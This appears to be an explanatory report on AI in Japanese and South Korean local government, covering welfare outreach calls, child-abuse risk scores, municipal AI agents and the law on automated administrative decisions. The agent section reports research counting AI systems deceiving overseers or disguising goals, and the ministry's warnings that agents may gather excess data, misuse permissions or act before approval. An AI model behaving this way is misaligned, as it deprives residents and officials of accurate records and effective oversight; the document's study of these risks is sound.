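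Automated calls work best when the question has a clear answer. *CareCall* (2020) describes an early Korean system for people who had been in contact with COVID-19 patients. It called them twice a day to ask yes-or-no questions about fever and respiratory symptoms, using speech recognition, language understanding and a synthetic voice. Over three months of use in South Korea and Japan, its developers counted 0.9% false positives and one missed case. Whether one missed case is a good result depends on how many people actually had symptoms.

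CLOVA CareCall, a later service from the Korean internet company Naver, phones older people living alone to check on them. The COVID figures don't necessarily apply to these calls. A thermometer can confirm a fever, but someone who has stopped cooking and seldom goes out may still tell a caller that everything is fine. A neighbour or a familiar social worker might be more likely to notice the change.

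When an automated call finds a person in need, somebody still has to visit. In *소멸위험지역 노인돌봄체계의 현황과 과제*, Kim and Jeong (김세진 and 정찬우, 2026), of a state institute for health and social affairs, review care for older people in places at risk of disappearing. They cite a survey in which 26.4% of care providers in rural townships had trouble finding care workers. Automated calls would not relieve that shortage, and they would add to the work if they found more people in need.

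Kim and Jeong think remote services suit depopulating areas because staff there spend so much time travelling. South Korea has a health programme for older people that uses AI and connected devices, and an emergency service whose sensors automatically alert fire and ambulance crews. But the health programme admits only people on low incomes, and the emergency service covers disabled people and older people living alone. An elderly couple who both struggle to walk may get neither, excluded by officials' eligibility rules before any algorithm runs. Kim and Jeong want to open these services to every older resident in places at risk of disappearing, though they expect poor internet access to be another obstacle.

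Japanese governments have tried similar searches. Hiroshima Prefecture (広島県) began one for children in Fuchu Town in 2019 and extended it to Fuchu City, Kaita and Miyoshi by 2021. Its report on a national trial in the 2022 financial year describes how participating governments linked school, nursery, welfare and medical records to look for poverty, abuse and truancy, so that staff could offer help before a family asked. Hiroshima chose a regression model, which gives each factor a weight and adds up the results, so a social worker can see which records raised a child's score. This is difficult with more complicated models. Of the four municipalities, Miyoshi, in the mountains, most resembles a depopulating one, but the prefecture's partner in the national trial was Fuchu Town, a suburb surrounded by Hiroshima City.

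Toyohashi, a city of 366,000, uses electricity data to look for signs of frailty in older people who live alone. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (総務省) lists the method as a way to make home visits more efficient. It could also suit a mountain village that has someone to make the visits.

### Scoring the danger to a child

The most expensive of these experiments concerned child abuse. Japan's child guidance centres, which prefectures and some cities run, can take a child away from home, in principle for up to two months. They did so in 29,860 abuse cases in the 2022 financial year. Staff often have to decide soon after the first report. In April 2023, 48% of the centres' caseworkers had less than three years' experience.

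Japan's Children and Families Agency therefore developed a tool to support the decision. In *児童虐待評価AIをめぐる報道を振り返っておく*, Kishimoto and Kudo (岸本 and 工藤, 2025), of the University of Osaka, trace what happened to it. The often-quoted cost of about 1 billion yen comes from the Yomiuri newspaper. Kishimoto and Kudo think this figure covers several years of work from 2021, including specifications, prototypes and testing. The tool was trained on about 5,000 abuse records. Staff filled in 91 items about the child, the injuries and the parents, and the tool gave scores from 0 to 100 for the need to remove the child and for the risk of further abuse.

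Nomura Research Institute (野村総合研究所) ran the final test in September and October 2024 and describes it in *児童相談所業務におけるデジタル技術の利活用の在り方に関する調査研究事業* (2025). Centres in ten local governments, eight of them urban, supplied 100 past cases. Staff acted out the emergency meeting where they would normally decide, entered what was known at the time, and compared the scores with senior colleagues' judgement.

| Senior staff's view of the score | Need to remove the child | Further abuse |
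|---|---|---|
| About right | 37 | 49 |
| Too low | 41 | 36 |
| Too high | 13 | 7 |
| Range too wide to use | 8 | 3 |
| Could not say | 1 | 5 |

Newspapers reported that the tool was wrong in about 60% of cases. The agency counted 62 doubtful scores for removal, while Nomura counted 63 because it included one case in which staff could not say whether the score was doubtful.

The test measured how often the scores disagreed with experienced staff, so a disagreement does not prove that a score was wrong. Nobody knows what would have happened to each child under a different decision, and the staff were looking back at cases whose outcome they may have known. The centres also picked the cases to cover different kinds of abuse and decisions, so the cases were not a random sample. Even so, staff judged scores too low three times as often as too high, which is alarming because a low score might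 persuade someone to leave a child in danger.

Nomura blamed the form. It had no item for some important facts, such as a child's fear of a parent, or grandparents who could take the child in. Some items recorded that something had happened but not how bad it was, so a light scratch got the same tick as a mixture of old and new bruises.

Experts quoted in the press offered another explanation, that 5,000 records were too few for the software to learn from. If so, the agency could have kept the tool and collected more cases. Nomura rejected this explanation, arguing that if the form does not distinguish a scratch from repeated beatings, even a million completed forms will not teach software the difference. The test results fit that argument. Adding items to the form would not have been easy, because staff already had to agree on nearly a hundred of them while a child might be in danger.

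Nomura required that the tool never give a high-risk case a low score, and the tool did not meet this requirement. Nomura considered such errors unacceptable even though officials would have kept the final decision. The state would have supplied the same tool to every centre, each centre would have used it in its own way, and a low score might have given inexperienced staff a false first impression. The agency announced in December 2024 that it was postponing the release, although the story became widely known only in March 2025.

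The agency then funded software for a simpler task, transcribing and summarising interviews, because investigation and paperwork had taken up much of caseworkers' time in an earlier study. Across the study's eight small groups of caseworkers, the share ranged from 31% to 60% of working time. The agency still hopes to build a risk tool that learns from written case notes instead of ticked boxes.

### The 39% in Mie

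An earlier case had made the Japanese public suspicious of such scores. In 2023 a four-year-old girl died in Mie Prefecture, and news reports suggested that the child guidance centre had left her at home because AI had rated the need to remove her at 39%.

Kishimoto and Kudo show that the centre decided to monitor the family before the software produced the 39% figure. A nursery reported bruises in February 2022, and the centre judged them minor and found the mother cooperative. Staff ran the software the day after the decision. The girl died more than a year later, and nobody had updated the figure in between. A review panel found that the analysis had played almost no part in the decision and recommended making better use of AI.

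The number was the share of similar past cases in which the centres had removed the child. It reflected past staff decisions rather than the danger to the child, which many readers assumed it measured. The prefecture's two shelters had 35 places between them. If staff had sometimes left children at home because the shelters were full, those cases would have lowered the software's percentages.

Generative AI has different weaknesses. At a workshop that Chiba Prefecture (千葉県) held in September 2025, welfare counsellors tried a system that suggests questions and support plans and role-plays a colleague for practice. According to the minutes (*第３回デジタル化検討会 議事メモ*), it praised a remark that counsellors should avoid, and the developer explained that the current settings favoured praise. Its suggestions about local services were no better than a web search, because nobody had yet entered local data.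 Several counsellors worried that beginners given a ready-made list of questions would stop thinking about why each one mattered.

### What happens without an official?

The systems stop at different points:

| System | What the software produces | What officials still do |
|---|---|---|
| Nursery matching | A placement for almost every child | Set the points, check applications, handle exceptions, issue the decision |
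| Search for unmet need | A list of households to contact | Call or visit, and decide on help |
| Automated first call | A record of each person's answers | Choose whom to follow up |
| Child-abuse score | A number from 0 to 100 | Decide whether to remove the child |

Software has the most influence in nursery matching. An official issues the result, but nobody will repeat 1,500 hours of work to check it, so the software effectively decides for most families. Software has an intermediate role in other welfare systems. For example, a computer makes the first estimate in long-term care assessments, and a trial in Kobe may use AI to screen applications for public assistance.

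Software that searches for unmet need does not decide who gets benefits, but it has a large effect on who receives attention. A household that it misses can still apply, but no official will call. These errors are also the hardest to discover, because people left off the list of households to contact do not know that it exists. Parents who know their score, by contrast, will complain to the town hall if a neighbour's child gets the place they wanted.

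The evidence on accuracy comes mostly from cities. Matching has its best results where thousands of families compete, and only two of the ten governments that tested the abuse score were outside urban areas. A village would not normally run an abuse score, because the prefecture's centre decides whether to remove a child. The search for people in need is the most relevant use for a shrinking county, but its value depends on having enough staff to visit the people it finds.

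## What would change if AI agents handled whole procedures?

Most AI in town halls produces something, such as a draft letter or a list of households, and leaves the next step to an official. An AI agent carries out several steps toward a goal and can operate other software. For example, it could draft a letter asking for a missing document, send it, read the reply and update the file.

Most of today's agents are built around a language model. The model writes text, and the software around it treats some of that text as commands, such as looking up a resident or filling in a field. The software runs each command and gives the model the result, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished. If a chatbot misreads an address, the mistake stays in a draft until somebody uses it, but an agent may put the wrong address in the resident register before anyone checks.

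Japan's internal affairs ministry (総務省) has taken up agents quickly. In July 2025 a member of an earlier working group on AI argued that its report should at least mention them, according to the ministry's minutes. On 9 July 2026 the ministry opened a study group on AI transformation in local government, with agents as a main subject. The group's ten members include scholars, a lawyer and officials from four municipalities, one of them the small town of Tobetsu. The ministry holds the meetings in private and publishes slides and a summary afterwards. Jiji Press' *Japan Weighing AI Agents for Understaffed Local Govts* (2026) reported that local governments rarely used agents outside trials.

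### Following a change of address

Someone who moves to a new municipality in Japan files a moving-in notice at the town hall. The ministry gave the study group a six-step flow chart of what happens next. In the chart, the ministry suggests that AI could show officials similar past cases and that agents are worth considering. Other slides sketch possible tools for each kind of task. The last column of this table is an inference about what an agent would need permission to do if it handled the whole procedure.

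| Step | Tools in the ministry's sketches | What an agent would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The resident hands in the notice | Chatbot for questions | Take the notice and ask for missing details |
| 2. An official checks the contents | AI search for blank fields and missing documents | Judge the notice complete |
| 3. An official checks the person's identity | National ID card, AI comparison of face and photo | Accept or reject the match |
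| 4. The town accepts the notice | Automatic determination by AI | Accept or refuse the notice |
| 5. An official enters the data in the resident register | Data link between systems | Change the register |
| 6. The town notifies the previous municipality | Not specified | Send an official message to another government |

Steps 5 and 6 are the hardest to undo, although they look the most routine. In an invented case, Ms Hayashi moves to a village with her daughter, while her husband stays in the city for work. An agent mistakes this for a move by the whole household, registers all three in the village and notifies the city. The city then removes the husband from its register. His local tax and his place on the electoral roll depend on that register.

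An official at the counter would probably have asked about the husband. The ministry is testing AI on resident registration in Hamamatsu, and the city's representative made a related point at the first meeting, according to the ministry's summary. Blank fields are not a problem there, because the city is introducing counters where residents do not have to fill in the forms themselves. The slow part is confirming the contents, and the representative thought AI would be more useful for working out exactly what a visitor wants and entering it correctly in the notice.

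The ministry's sketch automates address changes more fully than benefits. For public assistance, long-term care and child allowances, AI does a first screening and an official checks the result. For a moving-in notice, the sketch shows only "automatic determination", with no check by an official. The sketch is an illustration for discussion, but it suggests that the ministry sees address changes as easier to automate.

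Reliability also falls as the steps add up. A system that gets each of the six steps right 98% of the time will complete only about 89% of cases without a mistake (0.98⁶ ≈ 0.89), assuming the errors are independent and nobody corrects them. An office that accepts 98% accuracy for a single check might not accept mistakes in about one registration in nine.

For now, an agent would often be unable to reach step 5. The ministry's papers for the study group's meeting on 4 November 2026 include a member's comment that many municipal systems have no interface for agents. Most municipalities also keep their office computers on a network without internet access. The ministry asked for this separation after a leak of personal data from the Japan Pension Service in 2015. An agent in the cloud could prepare the entry, but an official might still have to type it in.

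### Workflow agents and autonomous agents

The ministry divides agents into two types. A workflow agent follows steps that people set in advance. An autonomous agent plans its own steps and carries them out.

In one of the ministry's workflow examples, an official asks the system to arrange a business trip to a certain prefecture on a certain day. One agent looks for an earlier request to copy, checks the official's diary and calculates the fares and hotel costs. Once the official confirms the details, a second agent compares the request with the travel rules, and a third checks whether the budget can cover it. If neither finds a problem, the system approves the trip. Software called an orchestrator coordinates the agents.

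Dividing the work this way lets staff test the fare calculation separately from the budget check, and another department can reuse either part. If the system approves a trip that breaks the rules, staff can look at the second agent to find out why. The ministry therefore considers workflow agents suitable for established routines, such as checking applications for arithmetic errors and missing attachments, then sending them to the right official for approval.

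An autonomous agent could handle all the procedures for Ms Hayashi's move. In the ministry's example, a resident gives the municipality's agent a new address and asks it to deal with everything that follows. The agent works out which procedures apply, chooses their order, operates several computer systems and reports when it has finished. For the Hayashis, the procedures might include those for a school place, the child allowance and health insurance. Residents would no longer have to work out which counter to visit, but they might not notice if the agent overlooked a benefit.

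The ministry imagines a further change inside the town hall. Today the residents', tax and welfare sections have separate procedures, but many include the same tasks, such as checking identity or looking up data. An orchestrator could combine tasks from any section to handle a move, a benefit payment or a flood. This might suit a village where a few people already do the work of several departments. The data protection law would be an obstacle, because it restricts government bodies to using personal information for the purpose they collected it for. One member of the study group suggested defining that purpose by events in a resident's life instead of by individual procedures.

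The ministry's other example of an autonomous agent is one that drafts policy. After an official names a policy field, the agent collects statistics and examples from other municipalities, sets out issues such as who should benefit and where the money would come from, and compares options. It changes its plan if necessary, then presents a proposal. The agent can affect what the municipality decides even though it does not touch residents' records. If an official asks for ideas on childcare and the agent compares only three kinds of subsidy, the mayor may never consider keeping the last nursery open.

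These examples show that an agent's type is a poor guide to how much it can do without an official. The workflow agent approves spending, while the autonomous policy agent produces a document for someone to read. The ministry notes that one could also classify agents by how autonomous they are or by whether they can execute actions. When a town hall decides where to put its few checks, an agent's power to act may matter more than whether its steps are fixed.

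### What have governments tried?

The City of Osaka tested a workflow agent on the forms its employees use to report their commutes, which affect their allowances. The trial found that the agent could cut the time needed to complete and check a form by up to about 40%, according to the ministry's slides, which give no error rate. A village with few employees would have few of these forms to check. Osaka also plans to test the method on applications it receives online.

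Kyoto Prefecture's digital department tested agents in the 2025 financial year, and other departments are now trying them. In one test, to guard against errors, three agents examine the same invoice, along with the contract and the proof that the supplier finished the work. One acts as the office that orders the payment, one as the office that pays, and one as the auditors' staff. A parent agent puts their findings side by side in a table. If all three agree, Kyoto presumes that a hallucination (a plausible but false output) is unlikely, and officials spend less time checking. Otherwise, officials focus on where the findings differ.

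How much does agreement prove? Suppose that each agent wrongly accepts or rejects 10% of invoices. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong together only 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001). The result changes if they share a weakness. These are the expected outcomes for 1,000 invoices:

| How the errors are related | All three right | They disagree | All three wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
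| Independent | 729 | 270 | 1 |
| Partly shared | 808 | 142 | 50 |
| Identical | 900 | 0 | 100 |

In the middle row, 5% of invoices contain something that misleads all three agents, such as a blurred figure in a scanned contract, and the agents make independent errors on the rest. Each agent is still wrong 10% of the time, but all three now agree on a wrong answer 50 times instead of once. They also disagree less often, so officials would have less to look into, and the system would seem more reliable even though it is less so.

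Kyoto's agents are probably only partly independent of one another. Their different roles may lead them to look for different problems, but they read the same documents, so a misprinted amount could mislead all of them. If they also run on the same language model, they would probably make the same mistakes about accounting rules. The ministry's description does not name the model or models.

The prefecture could find out by having officials fully check a random sample of the invoices on which the agents agree. In the middle row, about 6% of these would be wrong (50 of 858), so a sample of 50 would have roughly a 95% chance of including at least one wrong invoice. Finding none would make a shared weakness of this size unlikely, though it would not prove that the agents' errors are independent.

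The study group's own field trials in the 2026 financial year cover resident registration in Hamamatsu and public assistance in Kobe. Observers watch officials work and record each task, and the team then looks for tasks that AI could take over or support. It tests prototypes or existing products and redesigns the procedure. PwC Consulting runs the trials, and the ministries responsible for the two areas advise on whether AI may be used and whether rules would have to change.

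Public assistance is the harder of the two. After receiving an application, officials investigate several things at once, including the applicant's bank accounts, health, eligibility for other benefits and relatives who could help. They also visit the home before the city decides. The ministry suggests using AI to search the rules on other benefits and to transcribe the visit, and using data links for much of the rest. It lists agents only as something to consider, so either city could finish its trial without using one.

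None of these four trials is in a small rural municipality. Osaka, Hamamatsu and Kobe are designated cities, and Kyoto is a prefecture. Hamamatsu's representative warned that counter procedures, including identity checks, vary from place to place and that the city's own methods might not be typical. The ministry's plan for the next financial year is to add more procedures and trial sites and to put AI into regular use in several local governments, according to its project outline, *地方自治体におけるAIトランスフォーメーションに関する研究会（自治体AX研究会）*.

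The skills to build agents are also easier to find in the capital. The Digital Agency invited 34 national officials to a workshop on 17 November 2026 to prototype their own agents, with about 20 technical advisers from AI companies, according to 日本時事新聞's *政府職員が自らAIエージェントを試作 デジタル庁が初のワークショップ、27組織34人参加* (2026). A village with a single digital officer would have trouble freeing that person to attend, let alone to maintain an agent afterwards.

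South Korea's government is also speeding up the use of AI in administration. In *“지방정부 AX가 답이다”…AI 민주정부 실현, 현장 전문가 7인의 제언*, 최 (2026) reports growing support for the view that local governments will determine whether this succeeds, because they provide everyday services such as welfare and transport. It is unclear how many Korean municipalities have tested agents, and Lee and Eom's project counts do not separate agents from other AI.

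### How much freedom should an agent have?

At the July meeting, one participant pointed out that AI would not save enough work if officials checked every case, and called for a balance between human involvement and saving labour. Suppose a town receives 1,000 moving-in notices a year and officials spend 20 minutes on each, or about 333 hours a year. If an agent took over the work and an official needed 12 minutes to check each case properly, checking them all would take 200 hours, saving about 133.

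- If officials check every case, they spend 200 hours and the town saves 133.
- If they check a random tenth, they spend 20 hours and the town saves 313. But if the agent gets 2% of cases wrong, about 18 of the 20 errors will be among the cases nobody checks.

A village with 50 notices a year could easily check them all, which would take ten hours, but using an agent would save it less than seven hours. In the smallest places, then, the case for agents depends on using them for many procedures, or for work that nobody in the office knows how to do. If nobody knows how to do the work, the office may also be unable to check the result.

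Limiting what an agent can do is another way to prevent mistakes, but strict limits on access would remove much of the benefit of letting it plan its own work, while loose ones could allow behaviour that nobody intended. The ministry explains that conventional systems control which data a user can open and change, and rely on the user's judgement for the rest. An official with access to the whole register knows not to read a neighbour's file. The ministry warns that an autonomous agent might collect far more information than it needs, because nobody can specify in advance everything that is irrelevant. It might also use a legitimate permission for the wrong purpose, for example by "correcting" the records of Ms Hayashi's relatives while adding her to the register, or send personal data to an outside service.

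Speed adds to the problem because an agent could finish several later steps while an official was still considering whether to approve an earlier one. People can design a workflow agent to stop at a fixed point and wait, but this is harder if the agent chooses its own steps.

As evidence of such risks, the ministry cites research by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. The researchers examined more than 180,000 records of AI use posted on X and found 698 incidents related to scheming, such as an AI system deceiving its overseers or disguising its goals. The number rose 4.9-fold in about six months. These findings suggest that officials should not assume an agent will stay within its instructions. But more people may also have been using agents and writing about them, so the increase does not show that each agent became more dangerous. The count also cannot show how often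 an agent would fail in a town hall.

The ministry proposes regulating what agents do as well as what they can access. An agent might be allowed to read the whole register but change only the entry named in the notice. At the November meeting, PwC described foreign companies that use conditions such as the amount of money involved and the system's confidence to decide which cases AI may settle and which must go back to a person. A municipality could similarly let an agent process ordinary moves but have staff handle partial ones. This would have protected Ms Hayashi's husband only if the agent had recognised the move as partial.

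One participant in July said that people alone might become unable to supervise more advanced AI, and suggested that AI systems could also audit one another. An auditing agent could review every case without getting tired, which the staff of a small office cannot do. But it has the same weakness as Kyoto's three agents. If the auditor misses the same kinds of mistakes as the first agent, it will approve them, and its approval may make officials less inclined to look. A municipality would still need people to check some cases independently to measure how often the auditor was wrong.

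The autumn meetings added detail but did not settle these questions. On 7 September the group heard from governments and outside experts about generative AI and how agents work. For the meeting on 4 November, the ministry sorted the opinions collected so far, including some from another of its panels, into four topics, one of which was agents. The papers call for a record of who delegated each task to an agent and for what purpose, which information the agent consulted, and how it reached its conclusion. With this record, an official could trace the husband's removal back to the point where the agent misread the notice, but the record would reveal the mistake only if someone had a reason to open it.

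According to the same papers, municipalities would find it hard to decide alone how much power to give an agent and who should answer for what it does, and they want national guidance. 日本時事新聞's *AI改革会議の初会合議事録、有識者9人の発言判明 AIエージェントの契約や自治体の費用負担* (2026) reported that the issue goes beyond town halls, as experts at a government council in October also asked for clarity on who is bound by a contract that an AI agent makes. The study group is due to review the field trials' progress in December 2026 and return to agents in February 2027. It plans an interim report for March, and Jiji Press expects the final one around the summer.

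## May a machine legally make an official decision?

An agent that refused someone's application for a benefit would be making an administrative disposition, the legal term for a binding official decision about a particular person or case. Approving a child allowance and ordering a restaurant to close are also dispositions. Summarising a meeting or listing households to visit is not one, however much it influences what officials do next.

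In Japan and South Korea, a lawful disposition generally has to meet four requirements:

- An authority with the legal power to decide, such as a mayor, makes the decision.
- The authority gives reasons, above all when it refuses an application or imposes a penalty.
- Before it takes something away from a person, such as a licence, it gives that person a chance to respond.
- The person can appeal, within government or to a court.

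Legislators wrote most of these rules when only people could decide a case, so they had no need to specify that a person must make the decision. South Korea has since dealt with part of the question by statute, while Japan is trying to answer it by interpreting existing laws.

### South Korea allows automation without discretion

South Korea's General Act on Public Administration came into force on 23 March 2021. Until then, much of the country's administrative law had developed without written provisions, according to the Ministry of Government Legislation (법제처, 2021) in its foreword to a translation of the act. Article 20 lets an authority make a disposition with a fully automated system, including one that uses AI, if a statute provides for it and the decision does not involve discretion.

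Discretion is an official's legal freedom to choose between several lawful decisions. If the law entitles everyone over 65 with an income below a certain level to a benefit, an official can only check the person's age and income. Lawyers call this a bound decision. If the law provides that a mayor "may" help people in difficulty, the mayor has discretion.

The first condition requires a statute, meaning an act of the National Assembly, so a county cannot authorise itself by passing an ordinance. Article 20 does not itself authorise any particular decision, and few other statutes do. One exception allows the food safety ministry to use software to accept import declarations for low-risk food without an inspector. The main welfare laws do not appear to contain a similar clause. A county that let software refuse welfare claims with nobody involved would therefore probably be acting unlawfully,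 even if every refusal was correct.

The General Act's ban on automating discretionary decisions gives way to special provisions in other statutes (법제처, 2025, Article 5), so the National Assembly could make an exception for a particular benefit.

Article 20 mostly permits AI where it is least needed. Comparing an income with a threshold takes only a few lines of ordinary code, although AI might help to read a photographed payslip. The claims that take up an experienced official's time are more likely to involve discretion.

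South Korea's data protection law adds a right to object to fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person's rights or duties. According to the translation in Prighter's *Rights of Data Subjects for Automated Decision*, this right does not cover dispositions under Article 20 or decisions based on the person's consent, a contract, or a specific legal provision or duty. A county might still face an objection if, for example, software automatically removed someone from a programme of welfare visits and the effect was serious enough. Someone who lost a benefit through an automated disposition would have to use the ordinary routes, such as an administrative appeal or a lawsuit.

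Both provisions apply only to full automation. If an official clicks "approve" at the end, Article 20 does not apply and the county does not need a special statute. This is the easiest way around the ban on automating discretionary decisions, and the article sets no standard for how carefully the official must review the decision.

The AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, also covers some of these partly automated systems. It classes certain uses of AI as "high-impact", including decisions by public bodies about who qualifies for public services. "AI business operators" that provide such systems must manage the risks, have people supervise the system, keep records and, as far as is technically possible, explain the main criteria behind a result. They must also tell people in advance that they are using high-impact AI. A public body can be an AI business operator if it offers an AI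 service, but it is less clear that the term includes a county that buys a tool for its own staff. The act does not provide the statutory permission that Article 20 requires.

### Japan is stretching its existing laws

Japan has no general provision that allows or forbids automated dispositions, and its data protection law has no equivalent of the Korean right to object. The AI act that parliament passed in May 2025 commits national agencies to using AI actively and makes local governments responsible for their own AI policies, but it does not specify who may decide a case.

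The internal affairs ministry (総務省) is therefore working from older laws. The Administrative Procedure Act governs what an authority does before a disposition, and the Administrative Appeal Act governs challenges afterwards. The procedure act applies to a municipality's dispositions based on national law, such as those on public assistance, but not to those based on its own ordinances. The appeal act applies to both.

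In December 2024 the ministry set up a study group on how these laws apply to AI. The group surveyed national agencies and local governments that had used AI to support or replace human judgement, or had written rules for it. Its interim report, which the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications published in September 2025, found that none used AI directly in dispositions or had considered it. Respondents saw no legal problem, because they treated AI output only as a reference for officials.

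That finding depends on what counts as using AI "directly". The summary of the report by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications lists nursery placement among the cautious, supporting uses. That is formally correct, since an official issues each decision, but it leaves out the control that the software has in practice in a city like Saitama.

The group also found that officials were hesitating because they had almost no guidance on what was allowed. It recommended guidelines before any new law, because guidelines are easier to change as the technology develops. At a meeting in October 2025, one member argued that the group should respond to legal doubts by looking for solutions before resorting to restraint, according to 総務省's minutes.

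A draft direction for the guideline followed in May 2026. In it, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (総務省) argues that current law already lets an authority leave a considerable part of the judgement to AI, as long as the legal effect of the decision belongs to the authority. The ministry reasons that if the law accepts internal rules that let a section chief decide routine cases in the mayor's name, it can accept a similar arrangement for software.

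The ministry does not extend this reasoning to appeals. The appeal act disqualifies reviewers who have certain connections to a case, which implies that the reviewer is a person who makes the decision. AI may summarise the evidence or draft the reviewer's opinion, but the reviewer must make the final judgement. In Japan, AI could therefore make most first decisions while people decide the appeals. Human review would then protect only residents who know that a decision was wrong and have the energy to challenge it.

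The draft treats AI agents much like staff. An official gives the agent a goal, the agent does the work, and the authority bears the legal consequences, so the ministry sees no need to amend the procedure act to make agents the representatives of officials. The comparison is limited because a supervisor can question a clerk about a strange decision, and a clerk can refuse an unlawful order or face discipline. The ministry acknowledges AI's weaknesses, including biased data and opaque reasoning, and wants rules on which tasks an authority may leave to it and how to check the results.

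### What would the authority have to explain?

The procedure act requires an authority to publish the standards by which it judges applications, in as much detail as it can. Under the May draft, officials would have to check whether the software uses factors or cut-offs missing from those published standards. If it does, the authority may have to add them.

A refusal must also come with reasons. The applicant should be able to tell from the letter which facts the authority relied on, which rule it applied and how it used its published standards. A letter stating only that a model gave the application 43 points out of 100 would not be enough. AI may write the reasons, but an official must check that they are sound. The ministry recommends recording reasons for approvals too, because without them nobody could later work out why one person received a benefit and another did not.

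Before revoking a licence, an authority must hold a hearing, and the licence holder can ask to see the documents that support the case. The draft would give people access to the same kinds of documents whether or not the authority used AI.

These duties matter most when an official has discretion. If the law allows only one correct answer, a Japanese court can work it out and replace the authority's answer. If the law leaves a choice, the court mostly respects the result and examines how the authority reached it, including whether it ignored something relevant or considered something irrelevant. An authority that cannot reconstruct what its software took into account would struggle to show that it had weighed the right things, even if the decision was reasonable.

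The ministry suggests keeping records of how the system works, what staff entered, what it produced and the reasons for the decision. It has not decided how much detail to require, since too much record-keeping could use up the time that AI saves. Residents would not necessarily be able to read these records. National agencies would judge case by case whether a record counts as an official document under the disclosure law, and could withhold parts whose disclosure might harm the developer's competitive position.

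The draft sorts work by how routine it is and how close it comes to an official decision. For routine or internal tasks, staff would not have to recheck each output if the authority had tested the system and kept its data up to date. For difficult policy judgements, or work close to an official decision, people should examine the output before adopting it. The two measures can conflict. The minutes of a high-level policy meeting, for instance, cover difficult matters, but taking them is only clerical support.

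The same ministry has also given municipalities stricter advice. In July 2025 its working group on AI in local government said it was important to have a rule that a person always checks what generative AI produces, according to 総務省. The new guideline is mainly for national agencies, and municipalities could consult it alongside their own ordinances. At a July 2026 meeting of the ministry's separate study group on AI agents, officials reported that they were still working on the guideline.

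### Kobe's ordinance

In 2024, without waiting for the national guideline, Kobe adopted an ordinance that requires the city to assess the risks before using AI in ways that could seriously affect residents' rights. According to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (総務省) minutes of the July 2026 meeting, a representative of a city about to join the public assistance trial, evidently Kobe, said that the city controls its use of AI through an ordinance and that judgements affecting residents' rights need a more careful risk assessment.

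An ordinance binds a city more firmly than a guideline because the mayor cannot change it without the assembly. However, it cannot override national law, so Kobe could require extra checks on AI in public assistance but could not remove an applicant's right to be given reasons for a decision.

A small town could easily copy the text, but someone there would have to carry out the assessments. At the end of 2024, 1,004 local governments lacked even an internal guideline for generative AI. The 2025 working group suggested that several municipalities share an AI adviser, or that prefectures send one. Without such help, the assessments could fall to a village's only digital officer.

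### Two people apply for help

An invented example makes the differences between the two systems easier to see. A benefit is open to people with a monthly income below 2 million won. Mr Han earns 1.95 million, and a cousin sends him 80,000 won in some months. The rules count regular gifts as income but ignore occasional ones. Mr Han therefore qualifies only if the cousin's gifts are occasional, because regular gifts would raise his income to 2.03 million won.

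Comparing the applicant's income with the threshold involves no discretion. In South Korea, software could make the whole decision if a statute allowed it. Without one, it could do the calculation, but an official would have to decide. In Japan, on the ministry's reading of the law, a city could leave a similar decision to software without a special statute. The city would remain legally responsible and would have to give proper reasons for a refusal.

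But somebody has to decide what "regular" means. The cousin sent money in seven of the past twelve months. If the supplier set the software to count gifts as regular from six months a year, Mr Han would lose the benefit, but with a threshold of eight he would receive it. The Japanese draft would have officials look for hidden cut-offs like this one. Officials in a small office that bought the software ready-made might not know that the cut-off existed.

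Suppose that Ms Ono, who is 71 and lives in a Japanese mountain village, applies for public assistance. She owns an old car. Welfare offices normally expect applicants to give up a car, but they can make exceptions, such as for some people who need one to reach a hospital. No bus serves the village, and her bad knee makes walking difficult. A neighbour sometimes drives her to the clinic. The prefecture's welfare office would probably decide her claim, since few villages run their own.

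AI could search the rules, find similar cases and draft a recommendation. The ministry's draft does not forbid the office from relying on AI for the judgement too, but it would probably put a decision like this in the group where people should examine the output first. If the office refused, it would have to explain why Ms Ono could manage without the car. A court could then ask whether the office had considered her knee, or had assumed without checking that the neighbour would always be free. The office could not answer either question by showing that it had refused 80% of similar claims.

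In South Korea, Article 20 would rule out full automation if the law let the county choose whether to disregard the car. The county could still use AI to recommend a decision and have an official approve it.

### Where does discretion begin?

Suppose instead that the law required the county to disregard any car that "the household needs". The county would have no choice about what to do with a necessary car, but somebody would have to judge whether Ms Ono needed hers. Would that judgment count as discretion?

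German law avoids the problem by distinguishing a choice between lawful outcomes from a margin of judgement about whether a condition applies. Its federal procedure act allows fully automated decisions only if neither is present, according to the interim report from Japan's internal affairs ministry (総務省). Korea's Article 20 mentions only discretion. If that term is read narrowly, a statute could let software decide whether Ms Ono needs the car. If it is read broadly, her need is a matter of judgement, and the article bars full automation of the decision. The choice affects much of welfare law, which often uses words such as "necessary", "regular" and "unable to work".

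Korean administrative lawyers have been working on which official decisions a machine may legally make. *인공지능 행정에서의 기속과 재량* (2024) uses the distinction between bound and discretionary decisions to analyze the regulation of AI dispositions, and also covers partial automation.

The type of software matters too. The Japanese study group reviewed the literature and saw broad agreement in Europe that authorities should not use machine learning to make decisions automatically. Some European countries accept rule-based systems if people can appeal, and some take a case out of the automated system once the person objects. Korea's article expressly includes AI and does not distinguish between machine learning and rule-based systems.

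Rules that an authority writes for itself raise another difficulty, because discretion usually includes the power to depart from a general rule in an unusual case. When a city allocates nursery places by points, for example, a parent's illness may fit none of its categories. If the software never passes such cases to an official, nobody uses that power. This weakens the argument that the city already used its discretion when it set the points, and that the software only carries out a decision people have made.

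Competition for places also complicates the duty to give reasons. According to minutes from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, a member pointed out at the study group's February 2026 meeting that the draft seemed to be written for cases with one applicant and one authority. When applicants compete, a decision about one can change the result for others. To explain fully why a child did not get a place, a city might have to reveal details about the families that ranked higher.

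Japan's procedural rules for applications do not cover payments that a government makes, based on its own data, to people who have not applied. A household that the software misses also receives no refusal that it could appeal. The study group left this problem for later. It could arise soon in South Korea, where the government has announced plans for welfare that people receive without applying, along with support for public AI agents. *공공·행정 AI 활용, 설명성 갖추고 이의제기 가능해야* (전자신문, 2026) reports that participants at an event held by a society of administrative lawyers on 1 September 2026 called for such systems to be explainable and open to objection.

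### Who answers for a mistake?

Suppose the software wrongly refuses Mr Han a benefit of 300,000 won a month, and he goes without it for five months. If his appeal succeeds, the county has to correct the decision and should pay him the missing 1.5 million won. If he has also lost his flat because he could not pay the rent, he would need to claim damages for that separately.

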